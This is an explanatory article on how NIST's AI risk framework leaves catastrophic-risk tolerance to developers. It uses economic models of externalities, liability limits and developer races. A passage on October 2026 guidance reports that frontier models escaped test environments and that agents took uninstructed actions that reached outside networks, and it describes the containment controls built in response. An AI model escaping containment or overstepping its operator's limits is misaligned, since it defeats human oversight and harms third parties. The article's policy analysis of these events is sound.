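# Organization-Set Risk Tolerance and AI Catastrophes That Fall on the Public

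## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable under government frameworks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk management means identifying the harm an AI system could do, estimating how likely and how severe that harm is, and deciding which safeguards to apply and whether to go ahead at all. Several governments have published frameworks to guide it. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released on January 26, 2023. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency developed it through a public process that included a request for information, several drafts and multiple workshops, and its use is voluntary. It addresses organizations of every size, from a bank with a credit-scoring model to a frontier developer,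 a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Frameworks of this type use organization-centered risk management, which measures risk against one organization's objectives and lets that organization decide how much is acceptable. This approach has a long history in finance and cybersecurity, where a company that misjudges a risk usually bears much of the loss. It fits advanced AI less well because the worst outcomes under discussion would fall mostly on people outside the company that built the system. Critics argue that companies will therefore accept more catastrophic risk than the public would. Defenders answer that no government body yet knows enough to set a better limit, and that a flexible framework is more useful than an incorrect numerical limit.

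### The basic terms

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A fault with a one-in-ten annual chance of causing $1 million in damage and one with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of causing $100 million both carry an expected loss of $100,000 a year. An organization may still treat them very differently, since it can absorb the first loss but might not survive the second. NIST also counts favorable consequences, so a risk can be an opportunity as well as a threat.

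Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a party is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives, so it depends on the party and the objectives. A hospital and a game studio may run the same language model but tolerate very different error rates, because a wrong answer does different damage in each.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer that learns its model can help write malicious software might train the model to refuse such requests and screen accounts for abuse. Some requests will still get through, and the residual risk is the likelihood and size of the harm they cause. The developer decides whether to release the model by comparing this risk with its risk tolerance. If the residual risk is larger, the developer can add safeguards, cancel the release, or raise its tolerance.

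In enterprise risk management, an organization records all its risks in one register so that its leaders can compare them. Each entry typically describes what could go wrong, how likely it is, how severe the impact would be, and the planned response. A board can then weigh a currency loss, a factory fire and a data breach against each other when deciding where to spend the next million dollars.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who took no part in it. A tenant who stores gasoline in the basement of his apartment building saves himself trips to the filling station, but if it catches fire, his neighbors lose their homes too. Even if he weighs the convenience against the danger carefully, he may consider only the danger to his own apartment. The danger to his neighbors is then an externality.

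A societal-scale catastrophe is harm to very many people, or to systems a whole society depends on, far beyond what the responsible organization could repair or pay for. Examples would be an engineered pathogen that someone releases after getting help from an AI model, or a cyberattack by AI agents that cuts off electricity across a region for weeks. Nearly everyone harmed would be outside the organization that decided how much risk to accept.

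### How NIST assigns the decision

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Drawing partly on ISO Guide 73, a glossary of risk terms from the International Organization for Standardization, NIST describes tolerance as the readiness of an organization or "AI actor" to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. In this definition, the party that bears the risk is also the one pursuing the objectives. This fits a company that stakes its own money on a new product. It fits less well when one group pursues the objective and another is exposed to the harm, because the definition doesn't account separately for the second group.

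NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of "AI actors" as those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", including people and organizations that deploy or operate AI. This leaves out people whose only connection to an AI system is that it cut power to their town. The framework's chapter on its audience includes affected communities and advocacy groups, but their role is to inform the main audience of developers and deployers, not to help set the risk tolerance.

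NIST says organizations should first follow any existing regulations and guidelines on risk criteria and tolerance, whether these come from their sector, their profession or the organization itself. Where no established guideline exists, organizations "should define reasonable risk tolerance". The rest of the framework then takes that tolerance as an input and gives organizations a procedure for managing risks against it and documenting the work.

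When NIST published the framework, the US had no established tolerance for the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models, so these risks fall almost entirely under the fallback clause, which leaves each organization to set its own tolerance. The clause requires only that the tolerance be "reasonable", and the chapter contains no test of reasonableness. Two developers with identical models and test results could each follow every step, set different tolerances, and reach opposite decisions about release. NIST acknowledges that organizations may differ in tolerance because of their "particular organizational priorities and resource considerations". Such differences do little damage for most uses of AI, but where one developer's accident could reach everybody, the public's exposure depends on the most permissive developer, however cautious the others are.

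The second half of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, called the Core, also leaves the choice of risk tolerance to the organization. The Core has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with a list of outcomes for an organization to achieve. Under "map", the organization determines and documents its risk tolerances. Under "manage", it determines whether development or deployment of the system should proceed. An auditor could check that the organization has done both, but neither outcome gives the auditor a basis for objecting that the tolerance is too high.

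NIST advises organizations to fold AI risk into enterprise risk management. It writes that AI risks "should not be considered in isolation" and that handling them together with other critical risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy, will bring efficiencies. This reasoning is sound for much of what AI does in an ordinary business. A chatbot that leaks customer records raises the same privacy questions as any other software that does so, and a separate AI department with its own forms would only duplicate work. But the same advice puts a small probability of mass harm into a risk register meant to help leaders protect the enterprise, where it competes for money and attention with lawsuits, outages and missed sales.

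NIST had reasons to let organizations set their own risk tolerance. It is not a regulator, and Congress directed it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to produce a resource for organizations. NIST wrote the framework to be voluntary, independent of any sector and "use-case agnostic", and no single risk limit could suit both a music recommender and a tool that reads X-rays. The agency also warns that trying to eliminate all negative risk can backfire by spreading scarce resources over trivial hazards. A company that must choose which faults to fix needs some tolerance for risk, and for most faults it knows its own system best.

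These reasons justify NIST's choice not to set a general number for acceptable risk. They are weaker for the narrow class of harms that would be intolerable in any context, because the argument from context does not apply to those harms. NIST's lack of legal power is still a reason not to set a limit for them, since it could only recommend one that developers were free to ignore.

### Passages that point the other way

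The AI RMF covers harm to outsiders as well as the organization's own losses. NIST lists individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet among those who can suffer harm. The executive summary also includes a definition of social responsibility from ISO 26000, an international guidance standard, under which an organization is responsible for the effects of its decisions on society and the environment. A developer that left outsiders off its list of harms would therefore depart from the text. However, NIST does not settle how much weight harm to outsiders should carry. A developer could record a remote chance of a very large public harm, describe it fully, judge it tolerable in view of its commercial plans, and remain within the framework.

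NIST notes that risk tolerance also responds to legal and regulatory requirements, and to policies and norms established by communities, industries or policy makers. The chapter mentions a level of risk acceptable "to organizations or society", which leaves room for an externally set tolerance, meaning a limit on acceptable risk imposed by a regulator, legislature or other outside body. If Congress required frontier developers to keep the yearly probability of a given catastrophe below some figure, an organization could use that figure in the AI RMF without any change to the framework. The organization therefore sets its own tolerance only by default, as long as nobody with authority sets a limit.

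NIST comes closest to setting a limit when it writes that if a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". The last example matters most here because it applies even when no harm is occurring or imminent.

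NIST's clause on unacceptable risk can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, any system that carries a catastrophic risk is unacceptable whatever the developer's own tolerance, which means NIST has set a tolerance of zero or close to it for such risks. Every frontier developer that concedes a real chance of catastrophe from its models would then have to stop until it had dealt with the danger. On the loose reading, the clause applies only once a risk is "unacceptable" by the organization's own tolerance, and work may go on as soon as the organization finds the risk "sufficiently managed".

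The wording somewhat favors the strict reading, since NIST gives catastrophic risk as an example of unacceptable risk, not as something still to be weighed. In practice the two readings differ less than they appear to, because the chapter doesn't define "catastrophic", set a probability above which such a risk counts as present, or assign an outside party to check. The same paragraph begins with the risks that "the organization determines to be highest". Under either reading, the organization that would have to stop also decides whether the condition for stopping has been met.

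That judgment is hard to make even in good faith. NIST says there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and cautions that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. It also warns that a risk that cannot be measured is not necessarily high or low. A developer with no reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore has neither permission from NIST to treat that chance as negligible nor an instruction to treat it as present. NIST concedes that, while the problem of specifying tolerances remains unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". Societal-scale catastrophe is plausibly such a context, though NIST does not name it as one.

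The framework's approach to priorities has a related weakness. NIST suggests that systems may deserve higher initial priority if their outputs affect people or they train on sensitive personal data, and lower priority if they interact only with other computer systems. It adds that systems that never interact with people can still have downstream effects on safety. This caveat is now more relevant than the rule of thumb, because an AI agent that works only on servers and code would appear to be low priority under the rule, yet the federal guidance of October 2026 is largely about such agents.

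NIST says that residual risk, the risk remaining after safeguards, "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". The remedy it describes is documentation, which should lead the provider to consider the risks fully and should inform end users about possible harm from interacting with the system. End users who are told of the risk can stop using the product, but affected communities may not be using it in the first place.

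NIST does not claim that its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) can overcome a developer's reasons to accept too much risk. It says organizations need accountability mechanisms, clear roles, a suitable culture and incentive structures for risk management to work, and that use of the AI RMF alone "will not lead to these changes or provide the ...". According to NIST, effective risk management comes from commitment at senior levels and, where needed, cultural change within an organization or industry, and a company may lack either. The statement about incentives is fair warning to any government that treats adoption of the framework as a substitute for rules.

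### How far the revision has got

In June 2026, NIST's overview page carried a notice that the AI RMF 1.0, published in January 2023, "is being revised", and in August its online resource center still had a similar notice above each chapter. NIST appears not to have published a successor by December 2026, so the passages on tolerance, stopping and incentives remain current.

The known instructions for revising the NIST AI Risk Management Framework would not change who decides how much harm to accept. NIST reports that the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing them would shorten the list of harms the framework gives organizations to consider when they assess a system. Some outside proposals would go further and change what the framework counts, but the Action Plan's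 instruction did not come from them.

NIST has extended the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a particular technology or sector. The profile for generative AI, from July 2024, proposes actions for organizations to choose based on their own "goals and priorities". On April 7, 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Power grids and water systems are among the places where an AI failure could hurt the most bystanders, so this profile would be a natural place to set a firmer limit. But NIST says it will point operators toward specific practices "to consider", which leaves the decision to them.

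### The pattern in the documents of October 2026

Two federal publications from the autumn of 2026 show the same division of labor, one in general management guidance and the other in guidance for frontier developers. Both call AI "super intelligence" (SI), a term that covers AI in general and doesn't imply superhuman ability. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order told agencies to use the term in their official writing, except in statutory documents. NIST's center for testing advanced AI, formerly CAISI, accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

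*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) is a draft revision of NIST Special Publication 800-221, open for public comment from October 22 to December 7, 2026. It covers risk from information and communications technology, in which it includes cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, connected devices and now AI. It describes how the parts of an enterprise can record these risks in registers and pass them upward into a single profile for the whole enterprise. Its stated aim is to let organizations manage technology risk in the context of their "broader mission and business objectives", with oversight and resources from senior leadership.

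To combine such different kinds of risk, an enterprise needs a common unit. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the bulletin that announced the draft, explains that organizations can express risk scenarios in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" comparable to those for non-technical risks, so that executives can allocate resources across them. This conversion can leave out harm to outsiders. If a developer's security team thinks that an agent under test might break into another company's servers, it has to enter the risk in the register as consequences for the developer, such as legal costs, lost contracts, and bad press. The other company's losses count only to the extent that they lead to those consequences. The recorded risk is therefore smaller if the victims never learn who caused the damage or cannot sue, even though the damage to them is the same.

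Whether the draft's method counts harm to the public depends largely on how an organization defines its mission. A federal agency charged with public safety can record the full harm to the public as a mission failure, and a company whose charter commits it to public benefit could do the same, but the method doesn't require either to do so. The draft is general management guidance for organizations of all sizes and sectors, with AI as one of several topics, and it shouldn't be expected to solve the problem of catastrophe. It matters because it is the most recent federal advice on how to report AI risk to boards, and it teaches organizations to report that risk as harm to the enterprise.

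The second publication is aimed at frontier developers. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own toward a goal. That summer, several frontier AI companies had reported that their models escaped test environments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the guidance as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the sealed-off computing environments in which developers test models.

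NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. An agent that moves money without authorization or breaks into an outside network would count. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instruction would not, because the agencies treat that as an instructed action. They define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

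In a footnote to the definition, the agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. Organization-centered risk management makes sense for a target, because a company that guards its own network badly will be among the first to suffer, even if its customers suffer too. That reasoning is weaker when a company's agents attack someone else's network, because others may suffer first. The agencies nevertheless built the practices on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance and kept its assumption that the organization judges its own exposure.

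Before an agent starts a training run or test, the operator should restrict its access to what the task requires, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to stop it quickly. The operator should assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points in these controls. Independent external auditors and evaluators should assess the arrangements. According to lawyer Frances M. Green's summary of the document in the National Law Review, developers should carry out a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations or deployments, and start or resume only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. The Vanguard USA similarly describes the condition as senior leadership being satisfied with the risk levels.

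After an incident, the operator shuts down the affected agents, preserves evidence, rebuilds the system from verified copies, and tests whether the stronger controls would have caught the failure, for instance by replaying what the agent did. Before work resumes, the operator documents the recovery decision and the residual risk it has accepted. Finally, the operator notifies parties whose systems the agent compromised, meets any legal duty to report to the government, and voluntarily shares further details with NIST and the NSA.

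These practices are considerably more demanding than the AI RMF. They bring in outside auditors, require senior leaders to give approval at a set point, and leave a written record of what those leaders accepted, which a court or regulator could later read. Green expects the practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. But they set no limit on the risk. The auditors assess controls, monitoring and detection, while leadership decides how much risk is acceptable. Developers also partly decide how serious an incident is, since NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organization to establish its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

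Under the practices, effects on external systems bear on how severe an incident is, and operators should set up channels through which affected third parties can report problems. An executive of the security company Mitiga nevertheless argues, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the document addresses the laboratories and neglects those they harm. By his account, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four frontier developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of the outside organizations on his list was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. His company has an interest in selling protection to such organizations, and the notification practices answer some of his complaint. He is right, though, that the document is addressed to the laboratories, and this also affects who sets the risk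 tolerance, since the practices give outsiders information after an incident but no say beforehand in whether the run should start.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, describes a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. It distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST is considering a two-part update of its main incident-response guide, with the second part covering the latter kind of harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This would give harm to outsiders a firmer place in federal guidance than it has in a cybersecurity manual. But the planned work concerns how organizations respond after something has gone wrong, and a response may do little after a societal-scale catastrophe.

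### Other governments' frameworks

The US government is stricter with itself than with private developers. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as pre-deployment testing and an impact assessment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights or safety. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing. OMB thus sets the minimum safeguards from outside the agency, and the agency accepts whatever risk remains.

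A national standards committee wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The committee grades risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, so a state-led body sets the scale of seriousness. The framework is not binding, sets no numerical limit on catastrophic risk, and leaves developers, service providers and users to apply the safeguards. But separate, binding rules on generative AI give the regulator a say before certain public services launch.

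Singapore comes closest to the American model. The second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework (2020) advises organizations to decide on their commercial objectives for AI, weigh them against the risks in light of their corporate values, and use the probability and severity of harm to decide how closely humans should supervise the system. A companion framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, also starts by having organizations assess and limit the risks of their agents in advance.

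## Why might a developer's own risk tolerance be too high for the public?

The critics' claim is that developers will accept more catastrophic risk than the public would, even if they are honest and estimate the risks correctly. The argument has five premises:

1. A developer sets its risk tolerance by comparing what it stands to gain with what it stands to lose.
2. A developer cannot lose more than it is worth, and a societal-scale catastrophe could cost the public many times that amount.
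3. The benefits that a release brings to the public are too small to make up for this difference.
4. Neither the law nor competition makes developers treat the public's losses as their own.
5. Each developer considers only the risk from its own models, while the public bears the risks from all developers together.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion expects to gain $10 billion by releasing a new model. People outside the company would gain another $20 billion, for instance through cheaper software and better medical advice. The model also has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with $5 trillion in harm. These figures are invented.

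Assume that the developer is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about the average outcome. Assume also that after a catastrophe the courts would make it pay until it had nothing left. It can then lose at most $200 billion, so in billions of dollars the release pays for the developer if

10 − 200*p* > 0, which means *p* < 10/200 = 5%.

For everyone together, including the developer, the gain is $30 billion and the possible loss is $5 trillion. The release pays if

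30 − 5,000*p* > 0, which means *p* < 30/5,000 = 0.6%.

Compensation does not change the calculation for people as a whole, because it only moves money from the developer's owners to the victims. If the probability of a catastrophe is between 0.6% and 5%, the developer will release the model even though people as a whole would be better off without it. At 2%, for example, the developer's average net gain is $6 billion. Everyone else gains $20 billion from the model but loses an average of $96 billion in harm that the developer could never repay.

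The same comparison works for any figures. Let *g* be the developer's gain, *B* the benefit to the public, *W* the developer's worth and *H* the harm, where *H* is larger than *W*. The developer releases if *p* is below *g*/*W*, and release is good for everyone together if *p* is below (*g* + *B*)/*H*. The developer's limit is too high if

*H*/*W* > (*g* + *B*)/*g*.

In the example, the harm is 25 times the developer's worth and the total benefit is 3 times the developer's own gain. The developer therefore accepts a probability of catastrophe about 8.3 times too high (25 divided by 3). The table changes one figure at a time.

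| Change to the example | Developer releases if *p* is below | Release is good for everyone together if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% |
| Developer is worth $20 billion | 50% | 0.6% |
| Developer is worth $1 trillion | 1% | 0.6% |
| Developer is worth $1.67 trillion | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Developer is worth $5 trillion | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Public benefit is zero | 5% | 0.2% |
| Public benefit is $100 billion | 5% | 2.2% |
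| Public benefit is $240 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Harm is $600 billion | 5% | 5% |

The gap narrows as the developer's worth rises and closes at about $1.67 trillion. Above that, the developer is too cautious, because it would pay for a larger share of the harm than it receives of the benefit. A few of the largest technology companies are worth more than $1.67 trillion, so the premise about public benefits does not hold for every developer and every catastrophe. It holds most clearly for young companies with little to lose and for the worst harms. If the harm were $50 trillion, the gap would close only for a developer worth nearly $17 trillion, and no company has ever been worth that much.

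A developer may also fear ruin more than a risk-neutral one would, because its managers would lose their jobs and its founders would lose their life's work. But to lower its limit from 5% to 0.6%, it would have to treat losing everything it owns, worth $200 billion, as about 8.3 times worse than a risk-neutral developer would.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call the weak deterrence in this example the judgment-proof problem. It arises when a party could cause more damage than it could ever pay for. The standard account comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 in damage, he writes, will treat the liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all a court can take. Under strict liability, where a party pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, a risk-neutral party therefore goes ahead if

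*b* > *x* + *py*,

where *b* is its benefit, *x* the cost of its precautions, *p* the probability of an accident and *y* its assets. If it had to pay in full, it would replace *y* with the whole loss. With the figures above and no spending on precautions, this replacement would lower the developer's limit from 5% to 0.2%. That is stricter than 0.6% because a developer that pays for all the harm still doesn't receive the benefits that go to others.

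According to Shavell, the problem distorts two decisions. He imagines an electric utility with only $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and if it does build, it may spend too little on safety.

The second distortion is harder to correct in the AI example. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 2% and extra safeguards would reduce it to 1%. The safeguards would lower the expected harm by $50 billion, so they would be worth buying at any price up to that. But they would lower the developer's own expected loss by only $2 billion, so it would pay no more than $2 billion. Large public benefits don't close this gap if people get them with or without the safeguards. Even the developer worth $1.67 trillion, which makes the right decision about whether to release, would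 pay at most about $17 billion for safeguards worth $50 billion.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, a rule that makes a party pay only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the safeguards cost $3 billion and courts would accept them as proper care. Under strict liability, the developer refuses to buy them because they save it only $2 billion. Under negligence, it buys them because they free it from liability, which saves it $4 billion. But if the safeguards cost between $4 billion and $50 billion, the developer still refuses to buy them, even though the public would want them.

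A party that cannot pay for the harm also has little reason to insure against it. At a probability of 1%, a fairly priced policy covering the full $5 trillion would cost $50 billion. The developer's own expected loss is $2 billion, so 96% of the premium would cover losses the developer would never bear.

### Do developers consider only their own losses?

The people who run AI companies and work in them care what their products do to others, so it is not literally true that developers consider only their own gains and losses. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who were all at OpenAI, treat companies as purely profit-driven in much of *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but they describe this as a kind of worst case that they do not find plausible. They say that concern for others nearly always favors more caution.

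Even modest concern for others lowers the developer's risk limit substantially in the example. Suppose the developer values a dollar gained or lost by an outsider at ten cents of its own money. It then counts the public benefit as $2 billion and the $4.8 trillion of unpaid harm as $480 billion, so its limit becomes 12/680, or about 1.8%. This closes about three quarters of the gap between 5% and 0.6%, but the developer still accepts about three times as much risk as the public would want.

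This reply to the critics depends on whether a company still acts on its concern for others when doing so becomes expensive. That concern can also help only if the company has noticed the danger. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Kolt applies the term "black swan" to AI disasters that are extreme and hard to foresee. He notes that people tend to overlook rare disasters, and that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to measure. A company that uses similar methods might never enter such a catastrophe in its risk register, even if it would weigh the catastrophe fairly once it was there.

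### Would the law make developers pay?

The example assumes that a developer would lose everything after a catastrophe, but Kolt gives reasons to expect that it would often lose less. If a coding tool such as GitHub Copilot inserts a security flaw into a program, the software engineer who used the tool ends up with a worse product, but the people who use the program suffer most. They never chose the tool and have little recourse against the company that built it. Kolt compares this externality to carbon emissions.

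He names three more obstacles to recovering the losses. Victims may be unable to show that the developer was responsible, because the engineer should have checked the code. Each victim may lose too little to justify a lawsuit, even if the total is large. And the total may be more than any company or insurer could pay. Developers therefore bear "only a fraction" of the cost of the harm they cause, especially in a black swan.

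A developer will accept more risk if there is any doubt that a court would hold it responsible. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer has to pay, its expected loss in the example halves and its limit doubles from 5% to 10%. The size of this effect depends on the kind of catastrophe. An engineered pathogen might leave no evidence that its maker had used a particular model. A developer whose own agents shut down a power grid would find it harder to deny responsibility if investigators could read the agents' logs.

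Customers could also punish unsafe developers by buying from safer ones, but only if they can tell which products are safer. Kolt notes that engineers may be unable to tell how secure AI-generated code is, so they will not pay more for a safer tool. Askell and colleagues make the same point about AI systems in general. They add that waiting to see which systems fail leaves the public exposed in the meantime, and is a poor way to judge safety if the first failure might be irreversible.

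### Competition between developers

Competition gives a developer a further reason to accept risk, because a company that takes time over safety may lose ground to one that does not. In the process Askell and colleagues describe, one company spends less on safety to develop faster, and its rivals then cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies end up in much the same positions in the race as before, but all of them are building riskier systems.

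An example with invented figures shows why a company might knowingly join such a race. Two developers are each worth $200 billion. Each can be careful, with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, or rush, with a 2% chance. If both choose the same speed, each gains $10 billion. If only one rushes, it gains $16 billion and the careful one gains $4 billion. A developer that causes a catastrophe loses its entire $200 billion, so its expected loss is $2 billion if it is careful and $4 billion if it rushes. The table gives one developer's expected net gain in billions of dollars.

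| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 2 |
| Developer rushes | 12 | 6 |

The developer does better by rushing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush, and each expects $6 billion instead of the $8 billion it would expect if both were careful. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe rises from about 2% to about 4%. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would prefer that everyone cooperate, but each has reason not to.

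The race would stop if each developer had more than $600 billion to lose, because the extra 1% risk would then cost it more than the $6 billion it gains from speed. Askell and colleagues give a similar explanation for why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not compete by selling ever less safe medicines. Regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive for those companies, which keeps safety above a minimum level.

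Some of the developer's gain may also be business taken from competitors, which is no gain to the world. If that share is $6 billion of its $10 billion, the total benefit in the original example falls to $24 billion and the risk limit for everyone together falls to 0.48%. The developer's own limit stays at 5% because it still gains the full $10 billion.

In their race argument, Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that this may not be true for AI, because companies that enter later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A company far ahead of its rivals also has less reason to trade safety for speed. The argument is theoretical, and they present it as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a prediction.

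Kolt thinks these pressures already favor speed over safety. He warns that careful companies could fall behind until the companies most willing to take risks dominate the field. If so, concern for others would not protect the public for long, because the companies that showed it would lose influence over how the technology develops.

### How risks add up across developers

Suppose ten developers each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the public faces about a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe each year (1 − 0.99^10), and about a 63% chance over ten years at this level.

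Ten developers could each document a 1% yearly risk tolerance, stay within it and pass an audit while their combined risk reached 9.6%. Nobody would have decided that 9.6% was acceptable, and nobody would be responsible for reducing it. To keep the total at 1%, each developer would have to stay near 0.1%. No developer can work out this figure from its own system, because it depends on how many other developers there are and what risks they take. If ten more developers entered the market with the same tolerance, the yearly total would rise to about 18% even if the first ten changed nothing.

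The yearly chance of catastrophe depends on whether the models fail independently. If all ten had the same hidden flaw, so that either all or none failed, the chance would be only 1%, although the failures would all come at once. If no two could fail in the same year, it would be 10%. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between, since developers use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. Unless all the models fail together or not at all, the public faces more risk than any single developer has accepted.

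Benefits don't necessarily add up the way risks do. The tenth model that can write good software may bring the public much less than the first did, but it adds nearly as much risk. Its developer will still release it if it can win enough customers from the other nine.

### The banks before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks also decided how much risk to accept, and their losses spread to people who had no part in those decisions. Risk managers in finance use the term "risk appetite" for roughly what NIST calls risk tolerance. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) argues that an impoverished idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure at the heart of the crisis. In his view, enterprise risk management preserved the boundaries between organizations when it should have made managers look at the connections between them. He writes that such systems "cannot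 represent embeddedness in the sense of interconnectedness" (quoted in Eight to Late's 2012 blog review, *The illusion of enterprise risk management*). A bank could list the risk that its borrowers would default, for example, but have no entry for how its own collapse would affect other banks.

Power also worries about the comfort that records provide, because managers who must document every control spend their time producing evidence that they followed the rules and have less time to imagine what else might go wrong. This is a fair warning about AI frameworks that mainly require documentation. But his remedy is mainly for organizations to set their risk appetite through a broader discussion of values as well as numbers. That might make a developer's decision wiser, but it would not by itself give outsiders a say.

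*The Turner Review* (2009), by Adair Turner, who chaired the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, describes the FSA's earlier approach to supervising banks. Supervisors had assumed that a bank's managers and board could judge the risks of its business better than regulators could, and would balance risk and return well if the bank had suitable systems and skilled staff. They therefore focused on whether procedures were in order and paid less attention to whether the business itself was too risky. They also supervised banks one at a time, which the review calls "a common failing" of supervisors around the world. Several banks followed the same risky strategies at the same time, which endangered the whole system. NIST similarly assumes that organizations using its framework are well placed to judge their own risks.

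*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009) describes the belief that safe banks add up to a safe system as "a fallacy of composition". A bank that sells an asset when it becomes riskier is acting prudently. But if many banks sell at once, the price collapses, all of them look weaker, and they have to sell more, which endangers everyone.

The analogy with AI fails here. Banks endangered each other through the prices of the assets they all held, but an AI developer could cause a catastrophe alone, and reducing its own risk would normally make the public safer. The closest parallels to the banks' collective failure are the race between developers and the sum of their separate risks, and caution makes neither of them worse.

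The banking crisis is also weaker evidence about incentives than it first appears. Turner writes that many banks' business models were too risky even for the banks themselves, so part of the failure was bad judgment that cost their own shareholders. The crisis also doesn't show that outside limits would have worked. The economists point out that the banks at the center of the crisis were highly regulated, and that regulators already required them to hold capital to make them account for the costs their failure would impose on others. Turner found that the US had far more on-site examiners than the UK but was no better at preventing bank failures. Bank regulators also had a long record of earlier crises to learn from, which AI regulators do not have.

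### Developers would die too

Human extinction would kill the developer's leaders and their families too. It therefore differs from an ordinary externality like river pollution, which a factory owner can escape by living upstream. Some skeptics conclude that a rational and well-informed developer already has every reason to avoid it. On this view, the danger comes from ignorance, because nobody can predict the long-run effects of advanced AI. The remedy is then research into those effects more than taxes or limits on developers.

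Askell and colleagues accept that a company will not treat harm to itself as an externality, but say it may still give that harm too little weight. For example, suppose a release would bring an executive $100 million, and she would accept an additional one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in exchange. About eight billion other people would face the same additional risk. If each of them wanted only $1,000 to accept it, compensating them would cost $8 trillion. The executive runs the same risk as everyone else but gets far more in return.

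Her fear of death also restrains her less if she expects other developers to continue regardless. If her company and nine rivals each run a 1% yearly risk of causing extinction, stopping would reduce her own yearly risk of dying this way from about 9.6% to about 8.6%. She might even persuade herself that the world is safer if her company, rather than a careless rival, builds the most powerful system.

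The objection also hardly applies to disasters that most people would survive. A developer's leaders could reasonably expect to survive a pandemic that killed millions or a cyberattack that cut off a region's electricity for weeks. The objection is still a reason to doubt that developers would knowingly run a high risk of extinction for money, but it is much weaker evidence that they would choose an acceptable level of risk.

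### Reputation and public benefits can make developers too cautious

A company with a good reputation may lose more from an accident than its victims do. Suppose a new feature would earn the developer $100 million and bring the public $200 million in benefits. If the feature fails, it will cause $500 million in harm, and the scandal will cost the developer $2 billion in lost business. The developer will release the feature only if the probability of failure is below 5%, but releasing it would benefit society as a whole at any probability below 60%, so the developer withholds a useful feature whenever the probability is between the two.

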